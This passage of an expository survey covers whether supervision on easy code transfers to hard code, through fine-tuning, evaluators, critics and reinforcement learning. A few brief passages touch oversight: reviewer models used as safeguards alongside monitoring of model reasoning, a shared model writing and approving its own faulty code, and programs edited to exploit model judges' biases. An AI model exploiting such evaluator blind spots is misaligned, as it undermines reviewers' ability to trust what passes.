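The composed functions in that test were no longer than those in the training data. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested longer programs, written in Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. A Bash pipeline passes the output of one command to the next, so "head -5 | sort -r" takes the first five lines of a file and sorts them in reverse. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small 2026 model, on 119 single commands with trusted answers. The longer tasks came without answers, so the model wrote a command for each step, a program joined the commands with the pipe symbol, and the model trained on the result as the solution to the whole task. Over three rounds, it trained on pipelines of two, three and four commands.

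The model improved on pipelines of five and six commands, which were longer than any it had trained on. It made little progress when it trained instead on its own attempts at whole pipelines. The model had learned something general about joining commands, but much of its skill was tied to the particular commands it had practised joining. The researchers kept 30 commands out of the training pipelines and trained the model on them only singly. Across test pipelines of two to six commands, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in a training pipeline, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

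Every long solution in this experiment came from short ones, so errors in the parts could accumulate. Shin and colleagues prove a simple limit on the damage:

share of wrong solutions ≤ share with a wrong part + share that joining would spoil even if every part were right

If each of four commands is wrong 3% of the time and joining them never adds an error, at most 12% of the pipelines have a wrong solution. The researchers also showed how much the quality of the parts matters, using models that had to find routes through a chain of rooms. A starting model that solved single rooms 99.4% of the time reached 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved single rooms 79.9% of the time reached only 19.4%.

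Joining correct parts can produce a wrong result. The researchers had another model learn to add long numbers by adding blocks of digits and writing the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which gives 33105 instead of 3405. The late-fee error arises in a similar way, from a date function and fee code that each pass review. Training on the incorrect sums eventually made the model worse. Filtering them out fixed the problem, and the model still learned to handle the sums that the filter had removed. This worked because the researchers knew exactly when joining would fail. Joining is also unusually safe in pipelines, because each command receives only the output of the one before it, while two parts of a billing system may change the same customer record.

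*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules (2026)* gives another reason to doubt that imitation generalizes far beyond the length of its examples. Models fine-tuned on chains of three functions lost accuracy rapidly on new combinations as the chains grew towards eight.

### Imitation can make a model worse at the hard cases

Fine-tuning on easy material can also do harm. The clearest example in code comes from training a model to check programs rather than write them. A linter is a tool that searches code for violations of fixed rules, such as a password written directly into a file. *MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) used a linter's findings as the correct answers for about 53,000 training examples covering 50 rules. Each example included a description of the rule, so that the model could learn to apply any rule it was given. The hard test covered 15 practices that linters cannot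 check reliably. One is to avoid Python's ordinary random-number functions where security matters, which a checker can apply only by working out what the code is for.

The team measured success with the F-score, which combines the share of a model's warnings that are right with the share of real violations it finds. For Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning raised the score on the training rules from 22% to 83%. The score rose only from 34% to 38% on similar but new rules and from 38% to 39% on quite different rules, and it fell from 26% to 14% on the hard practices.

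The team then added preference optimisation, again using only the easy rules. They built the preference pairs by having the linter score several of the model's own answers to each example. The score on the hard practices rose to 70%, but the model now raised false alarms on about a quarter of the files without violations. The easy data had evidently contained enough information for transfer, but the model hadn't learned it through imitation. Imitation was still useful, because when the team skipped it for a version of the model that reasons before answering, the outputs broke the required format and the result was close to zero. Results from one model and one kind of checking don't establish how imitation behaves in general, and a small Llama model did improve slightly on the hard practices after fine-tuning alone.

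### Does easy data elicit a skill or teach one?

These results all bear on whether fine-tuning elicits capabilities or creates them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training (2026)* defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour the model could already produce, and creation as extending what it can produce. Hase and colleagues believe that their easy examples elicited knowledge. In the ByteDance experiment, the generator seems to have learned much of its skill from the fine-tuning data, since small changes to that data nearly eliminated that skill.

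The data a developer should collect depends on whether easy programs elicit a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. If they elicit the skill, a few hundred carefully checked functions may be enough, and improving the pretrained model will do more for hard programs than adding examples, because the model is limited to what it learned in pretraining. If easy programs have to teach the skill, they must contain every ingredient of the hard task. Fifteen-line functions don't include two payments that change the same record at once, for example, so a model that hadn't learned about such conflicts in pretraining wouldn't learn about them from these functions.

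There is now fairly strong evidence that elicitation happens, at least outside code. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which is less than the text of a typical date function. That is probably too little space to store a new skill, but it could be enough to make the model use one it already has.

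Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They record the model's loss on each new example just before training on it, and compare the total with the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of unseen examples:

excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (finished model's average loss on unseen examples)

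Here n is the number of training examples, and the result estimates how many bits of useful information the model absorbed from them. If a model already has a skill and needs about 5 bits to learn that it should use it, it will have absorbed 5 bits after 10 examples and the same 5 after 1,000. The amount per example falls from 0.5 bits to 0.005, and a steady fall like this points to elicitation. A model that lacks the skill might absorb 1 bit from the first 10 examples, because its predictions on unseen ones have hardly improved, and 2,000 bits from 1,000 examples. The amount per example then rises from 0.1 bits to 2 before it eventually declines, and this early rise points to teaching.

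Donoway and colleagues also tried teaching a model multiplication in a different notation before training it on the target task. Training could then elicit the ability instead of having to teach it, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* finds the same contrast between eliciting and teaching across several model families, and a single example was sometimes enough to reach much of a model's best performance. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, but not programming. The measure also assumes that the training and test examples are of the same kind, so an experimenter studying easy-to-hard transfer would have to track performance on hard programs separately.

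A test on code could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 easy solutions. Before training, the original model would attempt each hard program perhaps a thousand times, to show which ones it can already solve occasionally. If easy data elicits the skill, the pass rate on hard programs should rise within the first hundred examples and then level off, and nearly all the programs that the fine-tuned model newly solves reliably should be ones the original sometimes solved. If easy data teaches the skill, the pass rate should keep rising as examples are added, and the fine-tuned model should solve programs that the original never solved in a thousand attempts. In that case, removing one kind of function from the easy data, such as those that handle time zones, should lower the pass rate far more on hard programs that need it than on the others.

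## Training an evaluator on easy code and using it on hard code

A developer who doubts that easy solutions can teach a generator to write hard programs can use the easy code to train an evaluator instead. The generator makes several attempts at each hard program, and the evaluator picks one. People judge only the code they can check, and their judgements teach the evaluator to tell good programs from bad ones. That skill may carry over to harder code than the skill of writing programs does.

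### Why judging might carry over further than writing

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) assume in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that checking a solution is easier than writing one. If so, a model might learn to check solutions well enough from easy examples to do it on hard ones.

The training signal is also better suited to the purpose than imitation, which measures resemblance to a reference solution. An evaluator's label depends only on whether the program works, so two working date functions written in different styles get the same label. The evaluator is also trained on programs that fail, and some mistakes, such as a loop that stops one item early, look much the same in short and long programs.

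An evaluator can, however, learn a shortcut that works only on easy code. If most of the failed programs in its training data are long, it may mark down every long program, making it useless on hard problems. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, argues that coding agents can now generate complex candidate programs easily, and that verifying them reliably is the harder problem. Any automatic check only approximates what the user wanted, and users rarely specify that completely.

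Code is also easy to check only when the standard for correctness is clear, as it is for contest problems. The billing system lacks a clear standard because some of its requirements are unwritten. The case for evaluators is therefore strongest where someone could write down what "correct" means, even if nobody has time to check the code.

### Outcome reward models and best-of-n selection

An outcome reward model is an evaluator that predicts whether a complete solution is correct. It is usually a pretrained language model with an extra output that gives a single score. Using one on hard code takes four steps:

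1. The generator writes many programs for each easy problem, and tests or reviewers label each program right or wrong.
2. The evaluator learns to predict the label from the problem and the program.
3. The generator writes *n* different programs for a hard problem.
4. The evaluator scores all of them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The last two steps are called best-of-n selection. They need no solution, label or test for the hard problem. A common loss for the second step is

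loss = −[y × log s + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the probability of correctness that the evaluator predicts. As in imitation, the loss is largest when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Sun and colleagues train their evaluators to make this prediction at every token and use the prediction at the final token as the program's score.

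How much selection can help depends on how the generator's successes are spread across problems. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts works is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Picking one at random would succeed 3% of the time, so a perfect evaluator would raise the success rate from 3% to about 39%. But a 3% pass rate could also mean that the generator always solves 3% of the problems and never solves the rest. In that case even a perfect evaluator would not help, because it can only choose among programs that the generator has written.

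### What happened on contest problems

Sun and colleagues tried this on APPS with Code Llama, a family of code models that Meta released in 2023. They used introductory problems both to fine-tune generators and to train an outcome reward model of the same size. Their test set had 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. The table gives the 34-billion-parameter models' strict accuracy, which is the share of problems for which the chosen program passed every test.

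| Generator's training data | Choice of program | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | Greedy | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Introductory only | Greedy | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Introductory only | Best of 1 | 21.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Introductory only | Best of 4 | 24.0% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Introductory only | Best of 16 | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |

With greedy decoding, the generator always takes its most probable next token, so it produces one program. Best-of-n needs different programs, so the generator picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

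Going from one sample to 16 raised the number of solved interview problems from 10 to 32. The evaluator had trained only on introductory problems, so it must have learned something that also applied to harder ones. On competition problems the number rose from 0 to 3, which is too few to establish much. The average share of competition tests passed, a looser measure, did not improve between four samples (10.5%) and 16 (10.0%), and the generator trained on all levels scored 11.3% with its single greedy program. The models with 7 billion parameters gained less on interview problems, from 8 to 15, and the same on competition problems, from 0 to 3.

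Best-of-1 is a weak baseline because it is a single random sample. The same generator solved 18 interview problems with greedy decoding, so the evaluator's contribution was closer to 14 problems than to 22. That is still a large improvement, but it required generating 16 times as many programs.

The generator trained on all levels solved 15 interview and 2 competition problems, fewer than the easy-trained generator solved with its evaluator. This comparison favours easy training, because the generator trained on all levels had no evaluator and got one attempt at each problem. Sun and colleagues did not test an evaluator trained on all levels of APPS, so nobody can calculate the gap recovered for evaluators or tell whether labels on hard programs would have produced a better evaluator. Hard solutions seem to have added little to the generator, since with greedy decoding the easy-trained generator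 solved 40 of the 500 problems and the one trained on all levels solved 39.

### Scoring the steps in mathematics

Most of the study was about competition mathematics, where Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 of a standard collection as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. For these problems they could also use process reward models, which predict whether each step of a solution is right. People can label the steps, or a program can estimate the labels by completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right. On the data with human labels, an evaluator trained on both steps and final answers did better than one trained on either alone.

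The evaluator helped most through weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting beat plain majority voting, and by more on the harder problems. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. Plain majority voting among 256 attempts by a generator fine-tuned on easy problems reached at most 46.0%.

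They also used evaluators to reward a smaller generator during reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, the best run raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. The overall score therefore overstates the transfer to hard problems.

Neither technique is easy to apply to code. Two correct date functions rarely have the same text, so taking a vote would first require running the programs and grouping those that behave alike. Individual lines are also harder to label than steps in a proof. For example, whether a line is right to read "03/04/2026" as 4 March depends on which customer's invoice the date came from.

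### When the wrong programs are nearly right

An evaluator's work gets harder as generators improve, because the generators' failed attempts come closer to working. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) measured this effect with contest programs. The evaluator received lists of two to five programs for the same problem and had to identify, without running them, the only program in each list that passed every test. The wrong programs passed no more than half of their tests in the 50,000 training lists, but 70% to 90% in the hard test lists. The training and test lists had no problems in common.

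The best evaluator overall had 14 billion parameters. It was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice, and wrote out long reasoning before it answered.

| Test lists | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 88.0% |
| Programs from stronger generators | 83.7% |
| Programs edited to exploit known biases of model judges | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that were nearly right | 66.8% |
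| Random choice, for comparison | 32.1% |

On the nearly right programs, the evaluator kept about 62% of its advantage over guessing. That is substantial transfer, but it still chose wrongly in one list out of three. The small drop with stronger generators may understate the drop in practice, because the experiment kept only lists in which the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests. A stronger generator would also produce more near misses, such as a date function that fails only on 29 February.

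"Hard" in this experiment means that the programs are hard to compare. The problems behind the hard lists were not chosen to be more difficult, and the nearly right programs were shorter on average than the programs in the training lists. The result therefore shows how well an evaluator handles subtle faults in short programs, but not how it would handle long ones.

Reasoning made the largest difference on the hard lists. A model of the same size that wrote only short explanations chose correctly 44.2% of the time. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning during training from about 4,000 tokens to 8,000 and then 16,000, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.7% and then 66.8%. The kind of training mattered much less. Preference optimisation on a fixed set of examples reached 67.6% with about a fifth of the compute. A form of imitation, in which the evaluator repeatedly trained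 on its own successful judgements, reached 65.2%. Imitation may therefore transfer better when the model copies reasoning that led to a correct verdict than when it copies verdicts alone.

Ranking all the programs in a list was harder than finding the best one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is uninformative, the best evaluator's score fell from 0.60 on familiar lists to 0.31 on the hard ones. This matters for reinforcement learning, where training a generator requires judging which of two imperfect programs is better.

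The team also tested how well 21 evaluators could pick the best of 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and a perfect evaluator would have solved 26.2%. The trained evaluators solved between 16.6% and 24.8%. The best one captured about 87% of the possible gain over random choice, presumably because many of the wrong programs were easy to reject. None of the 16 programs worked for the other 74% of problems. A better evaluator can't help with those, so a developer should measure their share before spending money on evaluator training.

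### Reviewing one program against a written rule

A billing system usually gets proposed changes one at a time, so a reviewer has to judge each one on its own and find what is wrong with it. The fullest test of whether this kind of judgement transfers is the linter experiment by Naik and colleagues. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on faults that linters detect, then had it look for violations that linters can't detect. The test used 536 pairs of a file and a written practice, and about half of the pairs contained a violation. The table shows the results on these hard practices.

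| Stage of training | Warnings that were right | Violations found | Detection F-score | Localisation F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 17.2% | 25.9% | 8.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 43.3% | 8.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| After preference optimisation | 70.3% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 25.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model found about one violation in twelve, so a reviewer could infer almost nothing from the absence of a warning. After preference optimisation, it still missed three in ten. A team could use such a model to decide which files to read first, but couldn't safely skip the files without warnings.

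The final model's ability to detect that a file breaks a rule carried over to the hard practices far better than its ability to mark the right lines, which is called localisation. Its detection score was 78.7% on a test of linter rules and 70.4% on the hard practices, while its localisation score was 66.1% and 25.0%. Poor localisation hardly matters in a function of fifteen lines, but in a file of a thousand lines the reviewer still has to do most of the searching. A detection also counts as correct if the model marks the wrong lines, so some of the 70.4% may be correct verdicts reached for bad reasons.

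The final model raised false alarms on 24.5% of the combinations without a violation, or 63 out of 257. This is a bigger problem in ordinary code, where violations are rarer than in the test. If 50 of 1,000 files broke a rule, a model with the measured error rates would flag about 35 of them, along with about 233 of the 950 clean files. Roughly seven in eight warnings would be false, and reviewers would soon stop reading them.

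A version that reasoned before answering found fewer of the violations (49.6%) but raised false alarms in only 5.1% of clean cases. On the same 1,000 files, about a third of its warnings would be right. Developers can also adjust this balance during training. Naik and colleagues kept only 5% of the examples without violations when they built the preference data for the main model. When they removed all examples without violations, the model found 80.4% of the hard violations, and the share of its warnings that were right fell to 66.6%.

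The written rule seems to be essential to the transfer. Naik and colleagues trained another model on the same linter examples but replaced each rule with a general request to find problems with code quality. It scored 0% at detecting the hard practices, which they take as proof that the written rule makes the transfer possible. But a warning counted only if it named the exact practice, and a model that had never seen the name could hardly produce it, so the score doesn't show that the model noticed nothing wrong. This model was also only fine-tuned, without preference optimisation.

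Either way, a reviewer can use this method only to check code against rules that somebody has written down. If nobody has recorded that a customer who joins on 31 January should pay at the end of February, the model can't check whether the billing system charges them then. The rule can be brief, since removing the code examples from the prompt and leaving only the description barely changed the main model's score.

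Many of the hard practices also concern newer or tidier features of Python, such as a shorter way to merge two dictionaries, and code that breaks these practices often still works. Each test covered a single file, so a model could do well on all of them and still approve the date function and the late-fee code that together charge British customers a month early.

### Critics that explain the fault

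A critic is an evaluator that writes comments instead of giving a score or a verdict. Comments are more useful to a reviewer, because checking whether a described fault is real takes less time than searching for it. They are also harder to supervise, because someone has to judge whether a comment is right and whether the critic missed a more serious fault.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early answer to this problem. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

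The person judging the critiques knows where the bug is because it was planted, so they can supervise reliably even when the bug is hard to find. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Critics trained on unaltered code were worse, and contractors agreed less often about which critiques of that code were better.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT did better than people without it 60% of the time.

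The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This makes CriticGPT a good tool for assisting a reviewer, but the study was only a limited test of easy-to-hard transfer, because the planted bugs in the training data were harder for people to find than the natural errors in the test, and the code consisted of single answers from a chatbot.

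The later paper *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead of human judges. It rewarded a critic when the generator used its comments to produce a program that passed the tests, so nobody had to decide whether the comments were right. The critic and the generator started from the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

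On CodeContests, the generator solved 7.9% of problems at its first attempt, 11.8% after one round of comments from the trained critic and 16.2% after five. With comments from an untrained copy of the model, it solved only 9.2% after five rounds, partly because bad advice led it to break working programs. An intermediate critic, trained only by imitation, raised the pass rate to 8.4% after one round.

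The relative gains were larger on harder problems, though the generator initially solved few of those. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator it had not trained with, raising its pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained critic (35.5%) than with the trained one (34.1%). Xie and colleagues did not restrict the training set to easy contest problems, so these results show transfer to a stronger generator and to new problems but provide little evidence about training on easy code alone.

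Learning to judge code may also help a model write it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) added critique exercises to ordinary reinforcement learning for a model with 4 billion parameters, which then scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than the same model scored with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques gave a worse result than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Automated reviewers at work

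Companies have begun using such models on real codebases without waiting for a clean test of transfer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's automated reviewer as one of several safeguards, alongside monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer worked much better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines, as the late-fee error would suggest.

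OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software vendor's summary. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is far better than the one useful warning in eight from the earlier calculation, and it suggests that developers can trust such a reviewer enough to keep reading its comments.

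But reactions and code changes measure only the comments the reviewer makes, not the bugs it misses, which matter more if people stop reading the code themselves. When Anthropic checked its past incidents for such misses, they outnumbered the catches. OpenAI also uses the same Codex model to write and review code. If that model misunderstands how British customers write dates, it may make the mistake in the billing code and then approve it in review.

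## Reinforcement learning on easy programs, with tests as the judge

An evaluator can make the same mistakes as the generator, but a test runs the program and compares the result with an answer that someone chose in advance. If the expected answer for "03/04/2026" on a British invoice is 3 April, a program that returns 4 March fails, however convincing its code looks. Reinforcement learning with tests needs no other supervision, so a developer with good tests for short functions can keep training the generator on them for as long as compute allows. This training may or may not help the generator with programs that have no good tests.

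### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, training takes four steps:

1. The generator writes a group of programs, often eight.
2. A computer runs the tests and gives each program a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. The difference is called the program's advantage.
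4. The software makes the tokens of programs with a positive advantage more likely, and those of programs with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of eight date functions passes, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, so the working function gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If seven pass, each of those gets +0.125 and the failure gets −0.875. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing.

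Many versions also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one attempt in eight succeeds, this changes the success's advantage from +0.875 to about +2.65 and each failure's from −0.125 to about −0.38. Uneven groups like this one therefore gain influence relative to evenly split ones.

The chance that a group teaches the generator anything depends on the pass rate *p* and the group size *n*:

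chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate on the problem | Mixed groups, 8 programs | Mixed groups, 64 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

The top rows show why training on hard problems is inefficient, and the bottom rows show a problem with training on easy ones. People can judge a date function reliably, but a strong generator already gets nearly all date functions right, so in most groups every attempt succeeds. GRPO can therefore learn least from these easy programs, where the supervision is most trustworthy.

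### Tests for hard problems are hard supervision

Tests run automatically, but somebody has to supply the right answers. A hard contest problem comes with inputs and correct outputs, so training on it provides feedback on whether each of the generator's attempts at a hard task succeeded. Easy-to-hard generalisation means doing well on hard tasks without that feedback. A curriculum that moves from easy problems to hard ones may produce an excellent code generator, but it doesn't show that easy supervision was enough.

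Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, describe such a curriculum at the Chinese company Tencent. They first trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 9,000 contest problems of mixed difficulty. They then trained it on the hardest problems from a collection of 175, narrowing the set from 72 to 50 to 25, with at least 64 attempts at each problem. On 33 new Codeforces problems, the model's pass rate was 11.5% before reinforcement learning, 11.2% after the mixed stage and 18.2% after the hard stage. The final gain is about two more problems out of 33, so its size is uncertain. But all of it came after training on the hardest problems began, and a developer without tests for those problems could not have repeated that stage.

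Tests for hard problems are sometimes easy to produce, because a slow program that tries every possibility can supply correct answers for testing a fast and ingenious one. Where that works, developers should train models on the hard problems directly and don't need generalisation from easy ones. It doesn't work for the billing system, where the difficulty is knowing the right answer, such as when to charge a customer who subscribed on 31 January.

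An experiment can also use tests for hard problems in a less obvious way. Sorting training problems by a model's pass rate requires running the tests for every problem, including the hard ones.

### Which level of difficulty teaches most

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared difficulty levels directly. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote short programming problems, each inspired by a piece of existing code. It also wrote a reference program for each problem, which was run on a set of inputs to get the expected outputs for the tests. The same model, with its reasoning set to low, then tried each problem 32 times. Problems it solved in 81% to 91% of attempts counted as easy, 41% to 59% as medium and 5% to 16% as hard.

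The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, each on 3,036 problems from a single level. It used groups of eight, left out the division by the standard deviation, and repeated each run with three random seeds. It tested the copies on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and two sets of mathematics questions.

Training on easy problems gave the fastest early progress. Training on medium problems was slightly slower at first but led to comparable or better results overall, and the medium-trained model did better on both the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. The hard-trained model improved much more slowly because its attempts rarely earned a reward. It lagged on LiveCodeBench but stayed competitive in mathematics. In another run, a model trained mostly on easier problems improved on LiveCodeBench's easy problems but got worse at its medium ones. Sancaktar and colleagues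 suspect it had overfitted to simple tasks.

Hard training improved LiveCodeBench scores so little that the gap recovered would make easy training look more effective than it was. GPT-OSS-120B set the difficulty levels, so a "medium" problem was probably hard for the 8-billion-parameter model that trained on it. The study didn't measure how hard the problems were for people to check. Each problem requires a single function, so a competent programmer could probably judge many of the medium ones. If so, developers should collect the hardest programs that their reviewers can still judge reliably, rather than the simplest ones.

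Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend going further. They trained models on arithmetic word problems and on a puzzle about tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. For each model, they compared training on the 10% of problems it had solved least often before training with training on the easiest 10%, a middle group and a random sample. The table gives their results on the word problems.

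| Model | Gain from easiest 10% | Gain from hardest 10% | Mixed groups, easiest | Mixed groups, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 points | 34.2 points | 3.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 points | 39.4 points | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 points | 37.3 points | 6.6% | 40.2% |

The last two columns give the share of training steps in which a group contained both successes and failures. Across models and selection methods, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the gains. Results from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, support the explanation. Its groups were mixed 21% of the time even on the easiest problems, and it gained 36.5 points from training on them, compared with 40.3 from the hardest.

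The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The hardest 10% of a set of school word problems still produced mixed groups, containing both correct and incorrect answers, in roughly a third of the training steps, whereas the hard programming problems produced too few successes for fast learning. In both studies, the most useful problems were those the model solved only some of the time.

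Pikus and colleagues also report that only the hard-trained Qwen3-4B improved on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics test. It answered 40.0% of the questions correctly in at least one of eight attempts, up from 33.3%. The test had 15 questions, so it gained only one question, which is too little to establish transfer. Their method also saves less supervision than the idea of an annotation budget implies. They found the hardest 10% by marking the model's answers to the entire training set, which required correct answers for all of it.

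### Chains, curricula and a mixture of tasks

Easy problems may help more if they lead up to particular hard ones. Sancaktar's team tested this by having the large model write easier versions of 1,012 hard problems, making chains of three. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings. The medium problem is to find the smallest sector that covers a whole list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point of a network. All three require treating 359° and 0° as adjacent.

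The comparison set had the same spread of difficulty, but its easy, medium and hard problems were unrelated to one another. The team trained on both sets with an abrupt curriculum, which drew 90% of problems from one level at a time, and a gradual one, which mixed in more problems from the other levels. Under both curricula, models trained on the chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems. On the separate benchmarks, the chains helped only modestly under the abrupt curriculum and inconsistently otherwise. The models had evidently learned something about these families of problems that was of little use elsewhere.

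The team then tested the order of training on a larger set of about 25,000 problems.

| Order of training | Result on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| Easy, then medium, then hard | Fast progress and good results on easy problems, weaker results on harder ones |
| All levels mixed evenly | Disappointing, with the easy problems driving most of the score |
| Medium, then easier | More balanced, with better results on medium problems but little gain on hard ones |
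| Hard, then medium, then easy | Slower, with results that varied widely between random seeds |

The ordinary curriculum did poorly on hard problems even though it spent its last quarter entirely on them. Sancaktar and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety during reinforcement learning. A generator's attempts become more alike as training continues, and much of their variety may be lost while it trains on problems it can already solve. By the time the hard problems arrive, its attempts no longer vary enough to find a solution. The run that began with medium problems fits this explanation. Its scores on medium and hard problems levelled off, and sometimes fell, after it switched to easier problems about halfway through. The team did not show that this reversed order is better than training on medium problems throughout.

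Varying the kind of task gave a clearer benefit. One model trained on 20,000 problems that asked for a program. Another trained on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program violate a stated property. The second model did better in mathematics. In code, it did slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better with ten, and it did not overfit to easy problems.

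Two of these extra tasks are attractive to a developer with few reliable labels because the computer can mark them without anyone's judgement. Running the late-fee code shows what it returns for a given invoice, however complicated the code is. Learning to predict that result might teach a model how the parts of a large program interact. It can't teach the model what fee the customer ought to pay, because the marking depends only on what the existing code does.

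### What happens when training contains only easy problems

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, ran one of the few tests that used no answers to hard problems in training. Each problem lists the steps of a job, how long they take and which steps must come before others, and asks for the shortest time in which the job can be finished. A problem's complexity is the number of steps plus the number of dependencies between them. The team trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them on more complex ones.

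They compared four methods. Plain fine-tuning trained the model on final answers without any reasoning. A second method imitated a stronger model's reasoning, and a third imitated the model's own successful reasoning over several rounds. The fourth was reinforcement learning using GRPO with groups of 16. All except plain fine-tuning improved results on the hard problems, and GRPO did best. Two of the three successful methods were forms of imitation, so including reasoning in training seems to matter at least as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

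For the main part of the study, the team wrote every problem in three forms: in English, as a bare network, and as Python code with its input. Training on one form did not reliably help with the others, even though the calculation was identical. Models that had learned to solve the problem as a network often failed to recognise it in English and added up all the times instead. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 78.2% on the English problems after training on networks and then English, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on English alone. Starting with Python instead of networks gave only 38.2%.

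A change in form was therefore a bigger obstacle than an increase in size. The date function and the late-fee change differ in both form and size. A contest-style exercise specifies the inputs and outputs exactly, while a request to change the billing system may come as a customer's complaint.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with models that write programs. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes a family of problems in which the program must simulate balls bouncing inside a polygon and give a ball's exact position at a stated time. Harder versions have more sides, faster balls or more objects. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 problems from the most basic level, 1,000 for each of six features such as gravity or a rotating container. The pass rate on the training problems barely changed for about 200 updates, then jumped to around 70%.

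| Test problems | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of two trained features | 60–70% |
| Special motions that need a different kind of solution | Near 0% |

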